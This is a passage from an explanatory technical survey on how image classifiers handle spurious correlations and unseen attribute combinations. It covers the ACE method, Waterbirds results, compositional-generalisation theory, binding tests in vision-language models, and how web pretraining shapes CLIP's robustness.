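The images with the highest value in each of the last two columns are the landbird on water and the waterbird on land. On the first image, ACE trains head A towards "waterbird" and head B towards "landbird", and on the second it does the opposite. The loss is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.40 = 1.14 for the first image and −ln 0.75 − ln 0.40 = 1.20 for the second, or 2.34 in total.

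A real update changes weights that all the images share, but suppose for simplicity that it moves each log-odds score by the target (0 or 1) minus the current probability. Head A's probability then rises from 0.80 to 0.83 on the first image and falls from 0.25 to 0.21 on the second, so it follows the background more strongly. Head B's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45 on the first and rises from 0.40 to 0.55 on the second, so it now gives the right answer for both birds. The loss falls to 1.62. The labelled images keep both heads accurate on the usual combinations.

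With a bound of 0.5, k would be 2, and both patterns would have the same top two images. Each head would then have opposite targets on the same image, which would push its probability towards 0.5. ACE reduces such problems by starting with a bound of zero and raising it after every pass over the data. Daniels and colleagues found that this gradual increase greatly improved results for a bound of 0.5 at low mix rates.

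### Tests of ACE

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman work, published a benchmark for the task before the ACE study. In its labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The new images include all four combinations, and a program has to produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression. The company reports that its method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 0.1 and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 0.3. It also warns that mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. Two classifiers that both detect the word would also average 0.75, since they would always be right about the word and right half the time about the expression.

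A reader of the announcement objected that this task is closer to clustering than to generalisation. A program could divide the new images into four clusters, match two of them to the labelled images, and build both classifiers by assigning the other two clusters in the two possible ways. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, but the objection does point to a limit of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, which don't prepare a classifier for a husky on sand unless animal and ground already vary separately in the new images.

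The 2025 study used six datasets in which the two concepts were completely correlated: points on a plane, digits joined to clothes, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds and CelebA without their minority groups, and a version of MultiNLI. Daniels and colleagues set the mix rate of the new data to five values from 0.1 to 1 and measured how well the heads recognised both concepts. With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 but did worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from their losses.

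The researchers used test labels to decide which head represented which concept. This is a fair way to test whether a method has learned both concepts, and if one head is much better than the other, a few labels would usually lead to the same choice. However, it leaves out the mistakes that someone with only a few labels could make when the heads are similar or both poor.

The study also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete:

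| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 88.9% | 74.0% |
| ERM | 51.1% ± 10.2 | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 60.2% | 68.7% |

ACE's lead of 3.2 points over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is small compared with the spread of 8.1 points in the DivDis result. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports between 81.0% and 85.6% for DivDis on this dataset, depending on the labels used for tuning. Both figures are well above ACE's score, but those results came from tuning on labelled images like those in the test set, while the ACE study used no such labels for tuning. Methods that directly rebalance the minority images reach about 90%, so disagreement between heads helps little when a sample already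 contains enough exceptions. ACE's clearest advantage in the table is its second head, which recognised the background in 90.7% of images. This matters because a person choosing between two concepts needs both heads to represent them clearly.

ACE also seems easier to tune without labels for the new images. *Diversify and Disambiguate* recommends choosing settings by accuracy on held-out labelled images, and shows that this works on ordinary Waterbirds. But when the correlation is complete, a head that has learned only the background classifies all of those images correctly. Daniels and colleagues found that the loss on held-out labelled images was unrelated to DivDis's test accuracy, while ACE's full loss, which includes the term for new images, tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly.

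All of this evidence for ACE comes from people with a commercial interest in it or from their co-authors. The company employs two of the study's six authors and paid for part of the work, and the paper describes ACE as "patent pending". The choice of datasets, mix rates and tuning rules could have favoured ACE, so results from an outside group would carry more weight. The study also reports two tests of whether a model can detect tampered measurements in text and code, in both of which ACE beat DivDis but did worse than an existing method.

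### Unknown mix rates and irrelevant disagreements

Developers rarely know the mix rate of new, unlabelled images. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with many different bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out images, because the loss should rise once the bound exceeds the true mix rate. This rise was a very strong signal on the artificial collages and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But the researchers used the true mix rates and the test results to set the cut-off for a noticeable rise, which they acknowledge is somewhat ad hoc.

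Heads can also disagree about something unrelated to either concept. Suppose the new photographs of huskies and lions come from a camera that prints the date in a corner. A second head could copy the first on images without a date and reverse its answer on images with one. It would be right on every labelled image and disagree with the first head on every new one, without learning anything more about the animals. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails in this way when telling new images from labelled ones is easier than learning the second feature. Daniels and colleagues describe a similar limit for ACE and suggest adding a penalty when the encoder's features differ between labelled and new images, but they have not tested it.

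Some methods need no new images. One, by Teney and co-authors, makes models rely on different parts of the input. With up to 96 models, it did better than DivDis on small collages of four pictures. But when the DivDis researchers implemented it and trained it on Waterbirds without the minority groups, it scored only 33.4% on the worst group. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT so that it needs no separate unlabelled set. Disagreement on the training images alone seems unlikely to help when the two concepts are completely correlated, because every head has to fit all of those images' labels.

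The number of concepts is usually unknown too. In the four-part collages, a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR photograph each predicted the label perfectly. Going from two DivDis heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. On the CIFAR photographs, it raised the best accuracy only from 51.5% to 53.4%, which is barely above chance and far below the upper bound of 68.7%. If the photograph was the intended concept, a person would be choosing among heads that had all failed to learn it. The person could discover this because even the best head would get many of the images chosen for labelling wrong, but only if they labelled enough images and those images had correct labels.

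## Recognising new combinations of familiar attributes

A sample is less ambiguous when two attributes vary separately in it, even if some pairings are missing. For example, a classifier that has seen red cubes, red balls and blue balls may have to recognise a blue cube. *Compositional generalisation* means getting such unseen combinations right. A classifier trained on Waterbirds would have to do this if the 56 images of waterbirds on land were removed from the training set.

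*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features on the same objects from new sets of objects, such as a stack of three blocks after training on stacks of two. Most experiments with image classifiers concern new combinations of features.

### When features add up

An encoder has *additive features* if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape:

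f(colour, shape) = u_colour + v_shape

The vector for a blue cube then follows from the three objects in the sample:

f(red cube) − f(red ball) + f(blue ball) = (u_red + v_cube) − (u_red + v_ball) + (u_blue + v_ball) = u_blue + v_cube

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers and places red balls at (0, 0), red cubes at (2, 0) and blue balls at (0, 2). Blue cubes must then be at (2, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). The max-margin rule for the three training vectors labels an object "cube" when its first number exceeds 1, so it classifies blue cubes correctly even though the training sample contained none.

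The sum fails when colour and shape interact. If the encoder recognises cubes by their edges, and edges hardly show on dark blue, it might place a blue cube at (0.5, 2) instead, and the same rule would then label it a ball. Only a blue cube could reveal this interaction, because the sample provides just three vectors, and any three vectors fit the additive pattern exactly.

Some attributes change an object's appearance in ways that depend on the object. Water makes a dog's fur cling but makes a street shine, so there may be no single "wet" vector that can be added to every object's vector. *DIFFCZSL* (2026), which studies unseen attribute-object pairs, points out that CLIP may match the two separately without modelling how the attribute changes the object. CLIP's vectors also tend to cluster by object, which leaves little shared structure for learning what an attribute adds.

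### Variety against quantity

Whether a network learns additive features depends partly on its training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the number of values of each attribute (n) and the number of combinations in which each value appears during training (k). With two attributes there are n² combinations, of which the network sees nk. The researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch on mostly artificial images, such as coloured digits, with a separate output for each attribute.

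With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on the six combinations they had seen. On the other three, digit accuracy was about 78 points lower, below the 33% expected from guessing. A colour shortcut can explain this, because each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training. A network that uses colour to predict the digit will rule out the third, which is the correct answer in the unseen combination.

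The clearest comparison of variety with quantity uses ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training images throughout:

| Combinations seen | Images of each | ResNet-50, unseen combinations | Vision transformer, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 750 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Doubling the variety raised the ResNet's score by 29 points. Each score is the average of the accuracies for digit and colour, so one of the two accuracies can be much lower than the score. If the ResNet always got the colour right, its digit accuracy would have risen from 32% to 90%. All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose when to stop training.

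More images of the same combinations helped much less. When the researchers enlarged the sample fourfold with n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points lower than on seen ones. But k = 1 gives every digit its own colour, so digit and colour are completely correlated, and more images of the same kind cannot separate them. A test on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, is more informative because each value appeared in two combinations. Extra images still brought no improvement there.

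Greater variety also weakens the shortcut, which could explain part of the gain. Knowing the colour leaves k of the n digits possible, so colour carries log₂(n/k) bits of information about the digit. That is 1.32 bits with 40 combinations and 0.32 with 80. But a weaker shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose when n increased and k stayed the same, which strengthens the shortcut. With k = 2, colour carries 0.58 bits when n is 3 and 2.32 bits when n is 10.

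Studies of image generators have found similar results. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that the number of distinct combinations matters more than dataset size. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers held out more of them, and extra data helped little.

Uselis and colleagues also looked inside their networks, and describe three phases as the share of combinations in training grows:

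- Below about 10%, the features don't reliably separate the values of an attribute, and accuracy on unseen combinations is at chance.
- Between about 25% and 75%, a linear classifier can read both attributes from the features if it is fitted to images of every combination. The network's own accuracy on unseen combinations is 60% to 80%.
- Above about 75%, the features become close to additive, and accuracy exceeds 90% on most of the datasets.

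In the middle phase, refitting the last layer would help, as it does with ERM on Waterbirds, but this requires examples of the missing combinations, which are unavailable here.

The study proves that when features are additive, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others, provided that the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. The proof averages the vectors of each seen combination, solves for the vector of each single value, and builds a classifier from the results. The networks in the experiments needed about 75 combinations before their features became additive, so the proof does not mean that a network could be trained from scratch on 20.

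### Why the features must also be orthogonal

Additive features do not guarantee that ordinary training will find the right classifier. Suppose that turning an object blue also shifts its first number by −2. Red balls and red cubes stay at (0, 0) and (2, 0), but blue balls are at (−2, 2) and blue cubes at (0, 2). These features still add up, and the rule x + y > 1, where x and y are the two numbers, picks out both kinds of cube. Yet a classifier trained on three of the four kinds of object may settle on a different rule:

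| Missing from training | Max-margin rule for "cube" | Answer for the missing object |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | x > 1 | ball (wrong) |
| Red ball | x > −1 | cube (wrong) |
| Blue ball | x + y > 1 | ball (right) |
| Red cube | x + y > 1 | cube (right) |

With the earlier features, where changes in colour and shape moved the vector in perpendicular directions, each of the four samples gives the same correct rule, x > 1.

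Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that this is not a coincidence. They consider m attributes with two values each, and an encoder that maps each of the 2^m combinations to a fixed vector. Gradient descent with the logistic loss trains a linear classifier for each attribute on a "valid" subset of the combinations. Under one rule, any subset of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half, is valid. Under the other, a valid subset consists of one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single attribute. For ten attributes, these rules require 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively.

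The theorem assumes that the encoder and its classifiers meet three conditions:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, some vector makes the classifiers output exactly that combination.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any valid subset are right about all 2^m combinations.
- *Stability*: the predicted probabilities are the same whichever valid subset was used.

If these conditions hold, the features must be additive, and switching one attribute must move the vector at a right angle to switching any other. In outline, with shape and colour standing for any two attributes, the proof runs as follows:

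1. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the max-margin rule. Stability makes this the same rule for every valid subset.
2. Some valid subsets contain only one cube. The max-margin rule gives the nearest examples on each side a score of exactly +1 or −1, so a lone cube scores +1. Every cube is the lone cube in some valid subset, and the rule never changes, so all cubes score +1 for shape whatever their other attributes. By the same reasoning, all balls score −1, and the scores for colour are also always +1 or −1.
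3. The weights of the shape rule point along the shortest path between a lone cube and the weighted averages of the balls in the subset. Since the rule is always the same, this path has the same length and direction for every cube. At its end, the colour score must lie between −1 and +1. The path therefore can't raise the score of a cube that starts at +1, or lower that of one that starts at −1, so it leaves the colour score unchanged. The only possible endpoint is the ball that matches the cube in every other attribute.
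4. Changing a cube into a ball therefore adds the same vector whatever the other attributes are, which makes the features additive. This vector leaves the colour score unchanged, so it is at a right angle to the weights for colour, and those weights point along the path between the two colours.

The converse also holds for two-valued attributes. If the features are additive and orthogonal, ordinary training on any valid subset gives classifiers that are correct on every combination of attribute values.

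These conditions are demanding, and Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. The skewed features in the table fail the theorem's conditions but still give the right answer for two of the four missing objects. A network can therefore pass a test on one set of unseen combinations without having orthogonal features. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed when the training subset changes, but an ordinary network's features depend on the sample too.

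Current encoders fit the predicted pattern only partly. Uselis and colleagues modelled each image's representation as a sum of one vector per attribute value, then measured how much of the variation between images this sum explained, counting only the directions that the linear classifiers use. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions of different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles.

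Encoders whose features were closer to additive also recognised more unseen combinations when the researchers fitted linear classifiers to 10% of all combinations. This correlation is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that additivity caused the better scores, since better encoder training might improve both.

### More than 5,000 trained models

Unseen combinations differ in how new they are. Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour, and the test image shows a small blue cube. Recognising the cube is easier if the training sample contains small red cubes than if it contains no small cubes. A network that has learned "small cube" as a single unit can handle the first case but not the second.

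Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, varied how many attributes test images shared with the nearest training image, while holding the amount and variety of training data constant. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets with labelled attributes. Nearly every model was perfect on combinations it had seen, and none could handle attribute values that were missing from training. For new combinations of familiar values, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared attributes. On two datasets of simple shapes, most models scored close to 100% until some test images shared only one attribute with the nearest training image, and then did much worse.

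The type of network made a large difference. Models that gave each attribute a separate network beat the best ordinary architecture, ConvNeXt, by about 21 points on average. But they needed several times as many parameters, so the researchers designed the *attribute invariant network*, which gives each attribute its own first layer and its own output and shares everything in between. The scores below are for the hardest unseen combinations, and an answer counts as right only if every attribute is right:

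| | ResNet-18 | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | none | 6–16% | 300–600% |
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (rendered scenes) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separate first layers stop errors in predicting colour from changing the layer used to predict shape, but the shape branch can still use colour, which remains visible in the image and correlated with shape in the sample. This may be why even the separate networks fail on about half of the images in two of the datasets. Both designs also need labels for every attribute.

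ImageNet-pretrained networks generally did worse here than networks trained from scratch, whereas in the data-scaling study every pretrained encoder did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which may have overwritten useful features, while the data-scaling study kept its encoders frozen. Architectures built for composition do not solve the problem in general either. Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) report in *COGITAO* that several learned to transform objects on a grid but failed on new sequences of familiar transformations.

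### Binding colours and relations to objects

If the vector for a scene with two objects is a sum of attribute vectors, a red cube beside a blue cylinder gives u_red + v_cube + u_blue + v_cylinder. A blue cube beside a red cylinder gives the same sum, so no classifier using only this vector could tell the two scenes apart. Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object is called *binding*. Additive features can represent binding only if they treat the colour of the cube and the colour of the cylinder as separate attributes.

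In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) used rendered scenes to test binding in three models that connect images and text. CLIP compares one vector for the image with one for the caption. ViLT processes the image and the words together in one network. Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to pick the caption that best fits an image.

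In the colour test, a model was given an image of two objects and had to choose the correct description of one of them from five options, such as "green cylinder". Two of the wrong options swapped the colours and shapes in the image, such as "green cone" when the cone was purple. The relation test had the same form, with captions such as "cube left sphere" and wrong options that reversed the arrangement. Random guessing scores 20% on both tests. A model that can identify which colours and shapes are present, but not how they are combined, should score about 33%, because it can eliminate only the two unrelated options.

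CLIP scored 34.3% on the colour test for the unseen combinations before any fine-tuning, close to what such a model would get. After fine-tuning on some of the combinations, the models scored:

| | Colours, seen | Colours, unseen | Relations, seen | Relations, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.4% | 23.4% | 72.2% | 34.8% |
| ViLT | 99.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 51.9% | 73.0% | 34.7% | 38.3% |

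Fine-tuning taught CLIP the combinations in the sample and made it worse on the others. It could still recognise the objects, since it scored 80.2% on the same unseen combinations when the wrong answers described neither object and came only from unseen combinations. It seems to have become biased towards familiar descriptions. ViLT's much better result shows that a model can bind colours to objects in unseen combinations, perhaps because ViLT's words and image regions can interact before it reduces the picture to a single judgement. But when a picture showed one object and the model had to choose among all 32 pairs of colour and shape, ViLT scored 77.2% on unseen pairs and Diffusion Classifier scored 99.5%.

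No model could reliably tell left from right in unseen combinations. CLIP scored 34.8%, but its score varied by 16 points between training runs, so its rank among the models means little. ViLT's results for relations may contain a copying error, because three of the four published scores after fine-tuning are the same as those before fine-tuning, shifted by one column, though Pearson and colleagues also describe ViLT as hardly better than chance on this test.

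CLIP's difficulty comes partly from its text encoder, which places "cube left sphere" and "sphere left cube" close together. Fine-tuning separated such captions in only a few cases, though it used just 440 images. All three models are several years old, so their scores do not show how well the newest vision-language models bind attributes. Diffusion models also have difficulty with relations. In the 2026 experiments of *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, holding out combinations did the most harm to spatial relations.

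## What pretraining on web images adds

A developer with a small, skewed sample can start from an encoder already trained on hundreds of millions of web images. The web has many photos of ducks on lawns and gulls on rooftops, and they are more varied than the 56 waterbirds on land. The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and captions to vectors of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pairs and rewards the two encoders for placing each picture close to its own caption and far from the others. If uᵢ and tᵢ are the vectors of the i-th picture and caption, scaled to length 1, the loss is

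−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(uᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) + ln( exp(uᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·tᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model matches a picture to its caption, and the second how well it matches a caption to its picture. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss penalises wrong matches that score nearly as high as the right one. Training with this loss is called *contrastive* training.

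CLIP can classify pictures without a labelled sample. The developer writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and CLIP assigns each picture to the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's vector. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification, although CLIP has usually seen many pictures of the class in pretraining.

The loss gives no more weight to the bird than to the water. If few other captions in the batch mention water, matching the pond in "a duck on a pond" is enough to find the right pair. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy is about ten points above the 60.0% that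 Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got from ordinary training on it. Both classes still lost accuracy on the unusual background, and the 95% correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds' training set cannot have caused that.

*From What to How* (2025) also finds a partial advantage. It collected over 220 cases in which parts of CLIP's image encoder responded to the wrong thing, then tested whether several CLIP models ranked real members of a class above misleading images. The models resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but they did much worse when the class name was ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine) or when the picture contained written words. Larger models did better throughout.

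### Effective robustness

Accuracy on new data tends to rise with accuracy on familiar data, so a higher score on shifted images may only mean that a classifier is better in general. *Effective robustness* subtracts this expected part. Researchers fit a curve β to a set of baseline classifiers, usually trained on ImageNet, that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. For a new classifier f, effective robustness is

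ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on ImageNetV2. The curve predicts 63%, so the model's effective robustness would be about 6 points.

A classifier's effective robustness can rise when the classifier gets worse. Suppose ordinary classifiers with 70% accuracy on photographs score 20% on sketches, and those with 35% on photographs score 5% on sketches. If half the answers of a 70% classifier are replaced with random guesses among 1,000 classes, it scores about 35% on photographs and 10% on sketches. That is 5 points above the sketch score of an ordinary 35% classifier, so its effective robustness has risen from 0 to 5 points. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data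 Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, found that some wordings of the class captions raised CLIP's effective robustness by lowering its accuracy.

### Captions or varied images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its captions, its loss, and the number and variety of its training images. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. They recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on these captions and another on the class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

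Their second experiment used a more varied collection, YFCC-15M, which has 14.8 million captioned pictures from Flickr, and removed most of the language from training. They trained an encoder on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches differently altered copies of the same image, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness, and earlier studies had found that shrinking a training set at random does not change effective robustness. That leaves the choice of images as the main cause of the robustness. Captions help indirectly, since they let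 people assemble a varied collection without labelling it.

The ImageNet-Captions models were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the original captions, so this test could have missed a benefit of language that appears only at larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the question as open and cites a conflicting finding that, with enough data and descriptive, consistent captions, contrastive image-text models are more robust than SimCLR models.

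### Removing familiar images and familiar styles

"Varied images" could just mean that the web collection already contains pictures like those in the test. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web has many drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of these sketches have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet.

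To test whether such matches explain CLIP's scores, they combined ImageNet with a version of LAION with repeated images removed. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION picture that was even closer to the sketch. This left the combined collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. They then trained CLIP from scratch.

| Test set | Images deleted, of 201 million | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
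|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |

An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a classifier therefore fell from roughly 36 points to 31, and close matches explain little of that lead.

The deletion still left many other drawings in the collection. A sketch of a cat could stay if the nearest test image was a sketch of a dog. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily pruned collection was still renditions, the paper's term for drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures.

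This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers to tell these apart, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as natural were correct. About 57 million LAION images passed. They also removed wrongly placed images from the test sets, and trained CLIP on equally large collections with and without renditions:

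| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The natural-only network was the best of the three on photographs, so generally poorer training cannot explain the loss. On most rendition test sets, it was around 40% as accurate as the network trained on the matching random sample, and this ratio stayed stable from 4 million training images to 57 million. The true loss may be slightly larger, because a 2% error rate would leave about a million unwanted images in the natural collection.

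The two experiments are compatible, though the later one rules out a broad interpretation of the first. CLIP does not need to train on a sketch of a dog very like the one in the test, but it does need some drawings in its training data. It may combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from drawings of other animals, which would be a case of recognising an unseen combination. Neither experiment tests this directly, since that would require removing only the drawings of dogs from the training data. Results from the natural-only network show that some knowledge carries over from photographs, and networks trained on more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given score.

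### How often a concept appears

A collection can contain every style and still have few examples of a particular concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in five pretraining collections. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

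Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in a concept's images therefore adds the same number of points to accuracy. If b were 15 points and a concept with 1,000 images had 45% accuracy, reaching 60% would take 10,000 images and reaching 75% would take 100,000. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the collections. A larger web crawl would probably have similar gaps, since correlations between the four collections' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

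Rare concepts might also be harder to recognise, such as obscure species that look much like their relatives, so a correlation alone does not show that frequency matters. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend after removing the 50 million LAION images closest to the test sets, and again in models trained only on generated images with a different mix of concepts. These checks make frequency a more plausible cause, but a stricter test would vary the number of training images of one concept. The line also describes averages over many concepts, so it predicts accuracy less well for a single class.

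The Let It Wag! test set covers the 290 rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each additional point on ImageNet.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A count of duck pictures does not show how many of the ducks were on land, but researchers can measure CLIP's reliance on backgrounds by editing them. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. The accuracy of one mid-sized CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, though it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Part of the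 drop may have occurred because the editing can also alter the object.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal from unedited photographs in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model on them and kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. For polar bears, the model scored 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

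Other CLIP models also lost accuracy, by amounts that depended on their size and training data:

| Image encoder | Training collection | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
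| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Five times as much data from the same source made little difference, while larger encoders and better-filtered data helped more. Part of the improvement comes from higher overall accuracy. From the first row to the DataComp row, the drop shrinks by 55% in percentage points but only by 28% on the probit scale.

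Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal. This is weak evidence that ImageNet training is safer, because they used a CLIP model to choose the groups. The five-point threshold is also low enough that some animals would meet it by chance. With about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per animal, the difference between two accuracies near 70% has a standard error of more than five points. But chance cannot explain a drop of 9 to 24 points in models that were not used in the selection.

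It is less certain that the background causes that drop, because the easy and hard groups show different animals. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed. If the method removes the background properly, those gaps must come largely from something else, such as the animal's pose, distance or visibility.

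Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They divided each image into regions, blocked the encoder from using one region at a time, and measured how much the match with the predicted class fell. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the influential regions lay mostly outside the animal. Such mistakes made up 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Since the groups' overall error rates were 32.1% and 46.6%, background-driven mistakes account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

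This count probably understates the share of errors driven by the background. A polar bear on grass lacks the snow that would have supported the right answer. If CLIP then calls it a brown bear because of its body shape, the influential region is the animal, so the method does not count the error as background-driven. CounterAnimal's full gap, however, overstates reliance on backgrounds.

### Fine-tuning on a biased sample

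Developers often fine-tune CLIP to raise its accuracy on their own task, but this can undo its robustness advantage. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that models became less robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet and lost *outlier features*, which are directions in the encoder's output with unusually strong activations. Only robust models had these features, but this does not show that the features cause robustness.

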